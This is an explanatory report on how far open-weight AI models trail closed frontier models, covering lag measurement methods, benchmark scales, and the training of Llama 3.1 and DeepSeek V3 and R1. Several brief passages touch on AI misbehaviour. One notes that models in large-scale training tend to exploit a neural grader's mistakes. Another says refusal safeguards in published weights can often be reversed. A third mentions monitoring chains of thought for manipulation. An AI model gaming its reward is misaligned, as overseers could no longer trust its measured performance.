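# The lag between closed frontier AI models and the open-weight models that match them

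## What the lag is and how it is calculated

The lag between closed and open-weight AI models is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers usually give it in months. Two careful estimates for the same period can differ by a factor of two, partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they define "months behind" differently.

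### Open-weight and closed models

A language model such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1 consists of a short program and a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through apps and programming interfaces. Meta, with its Llama series, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model counts as open-weight even if its licence restricts how it can be used or its developer discloses little about the training data. Some companies release both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b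 on 5 August 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5, according to the model database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

A developer cannot take published weights back. While a model is closed, its developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way around them, ban a user or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies, which people can share and run on unmonitored private machines. Refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that remains in published weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. Open weights also have benefits. According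 to AISI, they let an organisation run the model without sending data to a provider, adapt it to its own task, rely on a version that no company can change or retire, and do kinds of safety research that need access to the weights.

The lag matters for misuse because it limits how long a developer's safeguards can restrict access to a dangerous capability. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, people can download it without those safeguards. Defenders can use the time before then to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws known to be exploitable by the closed model. The protection can end before the lag does if the closed model's safeguards fail.

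### The lag and the score gap

Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to repair. The frontier is the best score that any released model of a given kind, closed or open-weight, has reached by a given date. Each frontier rises in steps as new models come out. The scores below are invented, and every release falls on the first day of its month.

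| Release | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A | closed | 100 |
| April 2025 | B | closed | 103 |
| July 2025 | C | closed | 106 |
| August 2025 | P | open | 100 |
| October 2025 | D | closed | 109 |
| January 2026 | E | closed | 112 |
| February 2026 | Q | open | 106 |

In February 2026 the best open-weight model is Q, with 106 points. C was the first closed model to reach 106, in July 2025, so the lag is seven months. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. In February 2026 the best closed model is E, with 112 points, so the score gap is six points. On a chart of score against date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two frontiers and the score gap is the vertical distance.

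The lag is roughly the score gap divided by the closed frontier's rate of progress. In the table, the closed frontier gains twelve points a year, or one a month, so a gap of six points converts to a lag of six months. The direct reading gave seven months because the frontier's score stays the same between releases, and E was already a month old when Q came out.

The rate used in this conversion has changed over time. Epoch AI measured it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale described below that combines many benchmarks. It found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. The rate for models without reasoning training was 6 points a year. A seven-point gap is therefore a lag of 14 months at the older rate but six months at the newer one, so the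 lag can halve even if open-weight developers come no closer in points.

### Choices that change the answer

Benchmark scores have some measurement error, so the treatment of near-ties can change the lag by months. A strict rule measures the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model, which gave seven months for Q. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this rule. A lenient rule measures the lag from the most recent closed level that is not clearly better than the open-weight model's score. If differences of three points in the invented table could be due to chance, D's 109 is not clearly better than Q's 106, and the lag drops to the four months since October 2025.

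Epoch AI uses the lenient rule, and in October 2025 it counted DeepSeek-V2, at 125 points, as having caught up with GPT-4, at 126. For its May 2026 estimate, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the scale each time, and accepted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. The average lag was four months by this test and six by the strict rule. The average score gap over the same period was eight points, which at 14 points a year converts to almost seven months, closer to the strict figure. Under the lenient rule, an open-weight model with few benchmark results can appear more up to date than a well-tested one, because its wider margin of error makes it tie with more closed models. The strict rule has the opposite fault of counting even a tenth of a point as a real difference.

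The lag also depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. An open-weight model that matched o3 in mid-August 2025 would trail it by almost eight months from the first date and by four from the second. Epoch AI dates Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, but Moonshot had announced the weights for the end of that month, and AISI was still waiting for them to test the model. For questions of misuse, the release date of the weights is the right one to use, because the developer controls access until then. The frontier also includes only released models. As Epoch AI points out, leading closed developers do not always release their most capable systems, so open-weight models trail the best systems inside those companies by more than the published lag.

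The average lag also depends on what is averaged. In the invented table, the lag is seven months on the day P comes out. It then grows by a day every day, because P remains the best open-weight model, and reaches almost thirteen months before Q appears and brings it back to seven. Measuring only on release days gives a lag of seven months, while averaging over all the days in between gives ten. Epoch's May 2026 estimate is a day-by-day average, whereas its October 2025 estimate averaged over score levels, so the two are not strictly comparable.

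### Looking backward and looking forward

The seven-month lag for Q measures how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have now reached. A defender who has just seen what E can do wants to know when open-weight models will reach E's 112 points, which nobody can measure in February 2026. If the lag holds at seven months, they will get there in August 2026, but this is a forecast that assumes open-weight developers will keep pace with whatever closed developers did last.

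A forward-looking figure calculated from past data is too low if it includes closed models that have not yet been matched, using their gaps so far. Open-weight models took seven months to match A, ten to match B (none reached 103 until Q did) and seven to match C. They have not yet matched D or E, whose gaps have lasted four months and one month so far. Including these two gaps gives an average of 5.8 months, but the final average will be higher because both gaps are still growing.

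Leaving out closed models that have not yet been matched makes the latest part of the series dip whether or not the true lag has changed, because the only recent models left are those that were matched quickly. Suppose an open-weight model with 109 points appears in March 2026. D then enters the list with a lag of five months, and the series 7, 10, 7, 5 would seem to show open-weight models catching up. But a closed model released in October 2025 can be on the list by March only if it was matched within five months. If its match had taken a year, it would be missing. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Their solution also works here. They would record an unfinished gap as "at least four months" and use methods that allow for such entries.

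Recording each completed gap under the date of the open-weight model avoids the bias. Gaps that closed in August 2025 and in February 2026 all have their full length, so the two months are comparable. However, the figure describes a level that closed models reached some time ago, and it leaves out levels that open-weight models have not yet matched. If open-weight releases stopped altogether, a chart of completed gaps would gain no new points, so it would not show the lag getting worse. The day-by-day count would show this, because it keeps growing until a better open-weight model arrives.

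### Composite scales

A single benchmark usually separates models well for only a limited time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top. Developers and testers also run different models on different benchmarks. To follow the lag across years, researchers therefore merge many benchmarks into one scale. Most of them borrow from item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Students who take different exams can be compared fairly only if the difficulty of each question is known. The method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using the record of who solved what. When researchers apply it to AI, they treat models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

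In the simplest version each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% when it is one unit below. The odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7 on every task. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each task by a single number, its difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures.

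The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and scaled the scores so that 200 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about three, and 400 more by about ten. If a model with 800 points solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, so a model with 1,200 points has odds of ten to one and solves the task ten times in eleven, or 91% of the time. If the 800-point model solves a harder task once in eleven attempts, the 1,200-point model solves it half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even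 chance of solving.

Plotting scores against release dates converts a gap in points into a gap in months. CAISI drew trend lines through the leading US models and the leading Chinese models and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. This is a comparison between countries, but it also measures the open-weight lag because the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested was open-weight. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different weighting would have changed the score and therefore the estimated lag.

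The ECI carries the idea over from single tasks to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one. Their scores can't be compared until a third model is tested on both and scores, say, 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Those two results indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be placed on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks,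 about a fifth of all possible pairings, and they dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer to ensure enough overlap.

The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information. The statistical fit gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also shows why slopes matter when describing a gap. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. For models at 140 and 150 points, the formula predicts scores of 39% and 59% on WeirdML, and of 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same 10-point difference in capability therefore produces a difference of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

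The ECI scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so adding a constant to every value fits the data equally well. So does multiplying every value by a positive number and dividing the slopes by the same number. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Under the strict rule, a lag in months does not depend on this choice because it uses only the dates and the order of the scores. This is a good reason to measure the lag in months rather than points.

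However, the order itself can change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores may shift slightly whenever new results enter the joint fit, and these shifts add up over a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, had 134.8 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 140.6 in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. Under the strict rule, its lag falls from ten months behind OpenAI's closed model o1-mini to seven months behind o1, also a closed OpenAI model, although Moonshot had not changed Kimi K2.

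The ECI also differs from standard item response theory by using average scores per benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight. A more serious limit is that the ECI uses one number for everything a model can do. That number predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one that involves images. If open-weight developers concentrate on some skills and neglect others, the lag will differ from skill to skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months on the ECI in May 2026 and about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers can also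 train towards well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores of those who do it most.

Even two broad composites can give different lags for the same model. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and yaroslavvb found that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. In Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the ECI, well below GPT-5.4's 156.5. The first closed model to score at least 152.0 on the ECI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so the same strict rule gives a lag of almost seven months.

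## From GPT-4 to Llama 3.1: a lag of about a year, March 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and open-weight developers took more than a year to match it. The match is usually dated to 23 July 2024, about 16 months later, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about a year. However, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier according to a calculation from December 2026. The 71-day figure measures something different from the longer ones, and they differ so much because closed models improved very little between GPT-4 and the summer of 2024.

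### The releases

The table lists the main models of the period, with ECI scores and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) from data Epoch AI published in October 2025.

| Release | Model | Weights | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.6 |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | open | 8.1 × 10^23 | 116.4 |
| 11 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | open | 7.7 × 10^23 | 118.0 |
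| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | closed | no estimate | 126.8 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | closed | no estimate | 127.7 |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | open | 7.9 × 10^24 | 122.0 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | closed | no estimate | 128.4 |
| 7 June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | open | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.5 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130.0 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.1 |

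GPT-4 used about 26 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B and scored nine points higher. Llama 2 70B was also well behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the two on four tests from that time. Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, on a scale where 100 is the period's best result on each test.

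More compute did not guarantee a better model. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates used almost five times as much compute to train Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, as Meta had used for Llama 2 70B, but Falcon scored only 113.6. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, beat Llama 2 70B with slightly less compute. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses only some of its parameters on any given piece of text, so it needs little compute to run for its size.

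Alibaba's early Qwen models improved quickly, from 112.1 for Qwen-14B in September 2023 to 125.5 for Qwen2-72B in June 2024. Qwen2-72B was a tenth of a point below GPT-4 and used a seventh of its training compute. DeepSeek-V2 had scored 125.3 a month earlier with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. These scores may overstate the models' abilities. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* checked who had run the tests behind 17 benchmarks and found that developers themselves had reported most scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), two of the main tests of those years. It also found that, before Llama 3.1, Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by notably more than open-weight models as a whole did.

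Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, closed the compute gap. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the model required about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). That is almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model and nearly twice that of GPT-4. No earlier open-weight model in Epoch's table had used as much compute as GPT-4, so by this measure, too, open-weight developers took 16 months to catch up.

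### What people believed in 2024

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (May 2024) concluded that closed models outperformed open ones. It compared ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, with the share of each model's code and data that its developer had kept closed. The most open models, such as Pythia and T5, had the worst ratings. But those were old or small research models, so their ratings are weak evidence of how far the best downloadable model trailed GPT-4.

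Others thought the lag was already down to a few months. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) pointed out that Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, tied with or beat Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on several benchmarks only one or two months after they came out. But Claude 3 Sonnet was the mid-sized model in its family, and matching a recent model that is not at the frontier does not show how long the lag is. GPT-4, which scores higher than Llama 3 70B on the ECI, had come out 13 months before it.

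Meta described Llama 3.1 405B as on par with GPT-4 and close to the state of the art. It compared the model with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, not the original. Across the 16 tests Meta reported, Llama beat that version on 14, tied on one and lost on one. Against GPT-4o, it won nine and lost seven, including the harder tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. Independent results were similarly close. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists 51% for Llama and 49% for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, it lists 50% for Llama and 51% for GPT-4o.

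In October 2024 Air Street Press, which publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, wrote that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more", citing Llama 3.1 405B. A month later Epoch AI published its estimate that the lag was about a year.

### Epoch AI's study of November 2024

TIME reported that Epoch's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the best open and closed models on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared training compute, because it had historically been a good guide to capability. They noted, however, that better algorithms sometimes let open models perform as well with less compute. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, said the best open model was on par with closed ones "but with a lag of about one year".

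The lag of about a year is an average of very different results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the study's range as roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to any particular ability. The figure of about 16 months is for one pair of models, the original GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI kept that pairing at the end of 2024, when its *2024 Impact Report* named Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, released that December, as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4.

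Epoch wrote that the lag gives policymakers and AI companies time to assess new capabilities before they appear in open models. It expected the lag to shrink, particularly if Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 4. The lag did shrink, but not because of Llama 4. Meta published the weights in April 2025, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5 on the ECI, below the 138.0 that DeepSeek-R1 had reached in January.

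### Sixteen months or 71 days

The figure of 71 days comes from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which applied the strict rule, ignoring measurement error, to scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and counted from the day each model's weights became public. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index is an item response theory estimate across the firm's tests. Raschka does not name the closed model that Llama 3.1 405B matched, but 71 days before 23 July 2024 is 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

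Epoch started its count at GPT-4, which came out 426 days before GPT-4o. Adding the 71 days between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gives 497 days, so GPT-4's level was available only from closed models for just over 16 months. A government wondering in March 2023 how long it had to prepare for a downloadable GPT-4 needed this figure. In July 2024, open-weight models had just reached a level that closed models had reached 71 days earlier, and that shorter lag was the one that a company choosing between Llama and the best closed models needed to know.

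Epoch's ECI table also gives both numbers under the same rule. No open-weight model reached GPT-4's score of 125.6 before 23 July 2024, and GPT-4o was the first closed model to reach Llama 3.1 405B's 128.1. The table is a useful check because Raschka's chart begins in May 2024 and so does not show whether an older closed model had already matched Llama 3.1 405B. A single open-weight release can also overtake several closed models after very different lags. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 after 16 months, Claude 3 Opus after about four and a half, and the April version of GPT-4 Turbo after three and a half. An average over closed models or score levels will fall somewhere in between.

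The 16-month figure is the more robust of the two. Under Epoch's later, lenient rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, which shortens the lag only to about 14 months. The lag is similar on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks with unpublished questions. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 there, even counting from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. All these figures start from a public release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so OpenAI had the model almost two years before anyone could download one that matched it.

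The 71-day figure depends much more on the choice of test. Epoch also scored the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and gave it 129.7 points. The first closed model at that level was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 33 days older. The lag is longer on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's other composite. yaroslavvb found that on this index the best open-weight model of December 2024 had only reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, released that March. Llama 3.1 405B scored lower still, so in July it was at least four and a half months behind. The current version of the index uses tests that are very hard for models of this age, and yaroslavvb warns that its ranking of the earliest models is unreliable. SemiAnalysis used tests from the period and also found Llama 3.1 405B behind GPT-4o, with 86 points to 95.5.

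### The effect of a flat closed frontier

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best closed score on the ECI rose by 2.8 points in 14 months, or 2.4 points a year. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the plateau to OpenAI's priorities, since it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster while working on reasoning models separately. The compute estimates fit this explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of mid-2024, used less than a third more compute than GPT-4.

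When the best closed models are barely improving, a small gain can move an open-weight model past more than a year of closed releases. Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.5 points, a level closed models had first reached with GPT-4 almost 15 months earlier. Llama 3.1 405B came out 46 days later, scored 2.6 points higher, and was 71 days behind the first closed model to reach its level.

If closed models had gained a steady 6 points a year after GPT-4, the rate Epoch measured for models without reasoning training, they would have passed 128.1 points in August 2023. The same Llama model, with the same release date, would then have been 11 months behind. At 14 points a year, it would have been 14 months behind. In both cases, the wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4 would still have been 16 months, because it depends only on when open-weight developers reached GPT-4's score.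 Much of the difference between 16 months and 71 days is therefore due to how little the best closed models had improved, and open-weight developers could not count on that continuing.

Measurement error also affects the estimated lag more when the frontier is flat. Epoch's table lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 125.6 points and the June version at 122.1. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. An error of that size in an open-weight model's score could change its estimated lag by more than a year.

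Closed models improved on GPT-4 more clearly on some tests than on the ECI. On WeirdML, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were clearly better than GPT-4. Epoch AI lists scores of 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21% for Llama 3.1 405B on the benchmark's second version. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 18% and Llama 3.1 405B solved 8%. The two models are only two points apart on the ECI, which understates how far Llama 3.1 405B was behind the frontier on these harder practical tasks.

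The plateau ended on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Meta's release, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It scored 134.6, beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.6 points. Closed models had gained slightly less than that in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

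## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: reasoning models matched in about four months, September 2024 to January 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. In competition mathematics, R1 was far better than o1-preview and about level with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December, but it did worse on several other tests. Depending on the test, open-weight models had caught up with o1 by January 2025, by May, or had still not caught up by August.

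### What o1-preview changed

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most of the compute behind GPT-4 and its rivals went into this stage. For o1, OpenAI added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to write a long chain of thought before answering, correct its mistakes, and try a different approach when one was failing. Its scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and they also rose when the trained model spent longer on each question, which gave developers a second way to use compute to improve answers.

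The gains were largest on problems that take many steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems and o1-preview solved 44.6%. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1-preview 73.3%. Human graders strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported difficulty writing puzzles that the o1 models could not solve and rated these models well ahead of every other model on the market.

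In its announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the method but did not disclose the algorithm, the problems used for training, the size of the model or the compute. The company also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. One reason it gave was that it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. This meant not training the reasoning to follow its content rules, which made it unfit to show to users. OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage". A rival could have used the raw chains as worked examples to train its own model.

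### How DeepSeek built V3

R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, whose weights DeepSeek published on 26 December 2024. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described its model in detail, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like Mixtral, but with many more and much smaller experts. In all but the first three of its 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 small networks, the experts. In each of these layers, one expert processes all tokens. For each token, a component called the router compares the token's internal representation with a learned vector for each of the other 256 experts and picks the eight best matches. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token.

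This design can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the bonus is lowered slightly for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones. DeepSeek also saved memory and time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which it said nobody had shown to work on a model this large.

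DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the parameters that a token actually uses, so the training compute was:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI lists the same figure for V3. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, more than six times as much, and Llama 3.1 405B took over eleven times as much as V3. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, V3 would have needed 6 × 10^25 operations, almost three times GPT-4's total. The V3 figure is more reliable than the GPT-4 estimate because DeepSeek published the numbers behind it and OpenAI has not.

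V3 used less compute but scored higher on the ECI, with 133.1 points compared with 129.1 for Llama 3.1 405B and 126.0 for GPT-4. (These scores come from the table Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. They are up to two points higher than in the October 2025 table.) In the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the period before reasoning models, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. By their measure, V3 had caught up with GPT-4o, the best closed non-reasoning model, seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release, but OpenAI had already released o1 by then.

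V3 became famous for its low stated cost. Pretraining on each trillion tokens took 180,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. All of pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final training stages took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

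The report states that this figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Since the figure is GPU hours multiplied by a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and does not show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. It is a fair estimate of what the run would cost a company that already had the finished training recipe and the data. Developing V3 cost more, but DeepSeek did not publish how much.

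The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also shows that DeepSeek trained V3 in mathematics, programming and logic using solutions written by "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". DeepSeek therefore had some version of R1 within three and a half months of o1-preview's release, several weeks before anyone else could download one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained version of V3 using only reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training problems, whose answers a computer could check, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in contest programming and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming, a computer ran the model's code against test cases. The researchers left out mathematical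 proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

The model also earned a reward for writing its reasoning first, between two markers, and its answer afterwards. The researchers gave it no examples of how to reason. They did not use a second neural network to grade these problems, because in large-scale training a model tends to exploit the grader's mistakes.

For each problem R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in 2024, then compared the answers with one another. Each answer gets a number called its advantage:

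A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Two other terms in the update formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 204. The model samples only four answers and gives 204, 190, 96 and 190. Ignoring the reward for format, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in its first attempt and less likely to reason as it did in the others. The next table gives the advantages for every possible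 result.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. This is one reason to sample many answers. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, four attempts will include a correct one only 4% of the time, but 16 attempts will do so 15% of the time. The method therefore also needs a base model that can occasionally solve some of the problems. V3 had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, and Guo and colleagues believe that this gave reinforcement learning enough good attempts to learn from.

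GRPO takes less computation than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward each partly written answer will earn. This prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the first model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did almost as well after careful tuning.

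R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and a total of 512 answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model learned to check its work without being taught to, evidently because answers that included checking were more often right and so training reinforced it.

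R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained V3. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people and V3 had rewritten in a readable style. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate many solutions and kept about 600,000, mostly by discarding wrong answers and unreadable text. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, then went back to the pretrained V3 and trained it on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness.

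R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only two points more than R1-Zero, so nearly all of the mathematical ability was present before the later training stages. Those stages improved other skills more, raising the score on a test of following instructions from 46.6 to 83.3 and the rating on the programming contest site Codeforces from 1,444 to 2,029.

Excluding trial runs on a smaller model, all this took 147,000 chip-hours, of which R1-Zero accounted for 101,000. At $2 an hour that comes to $294,000, about 5% of the stated cost of V3. A developer that already had a model as good as V3 could add reasoning for comparatively little money. Doing so improved the model about as much as a huge increase in pretraining would have. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model without reasoning training, used over a hundred times as much compute as R1 by Epoch AI's estimates, but scored 137.7 on the ECI, compared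 with 139.9 for R1.

### R1's scores beside o1's

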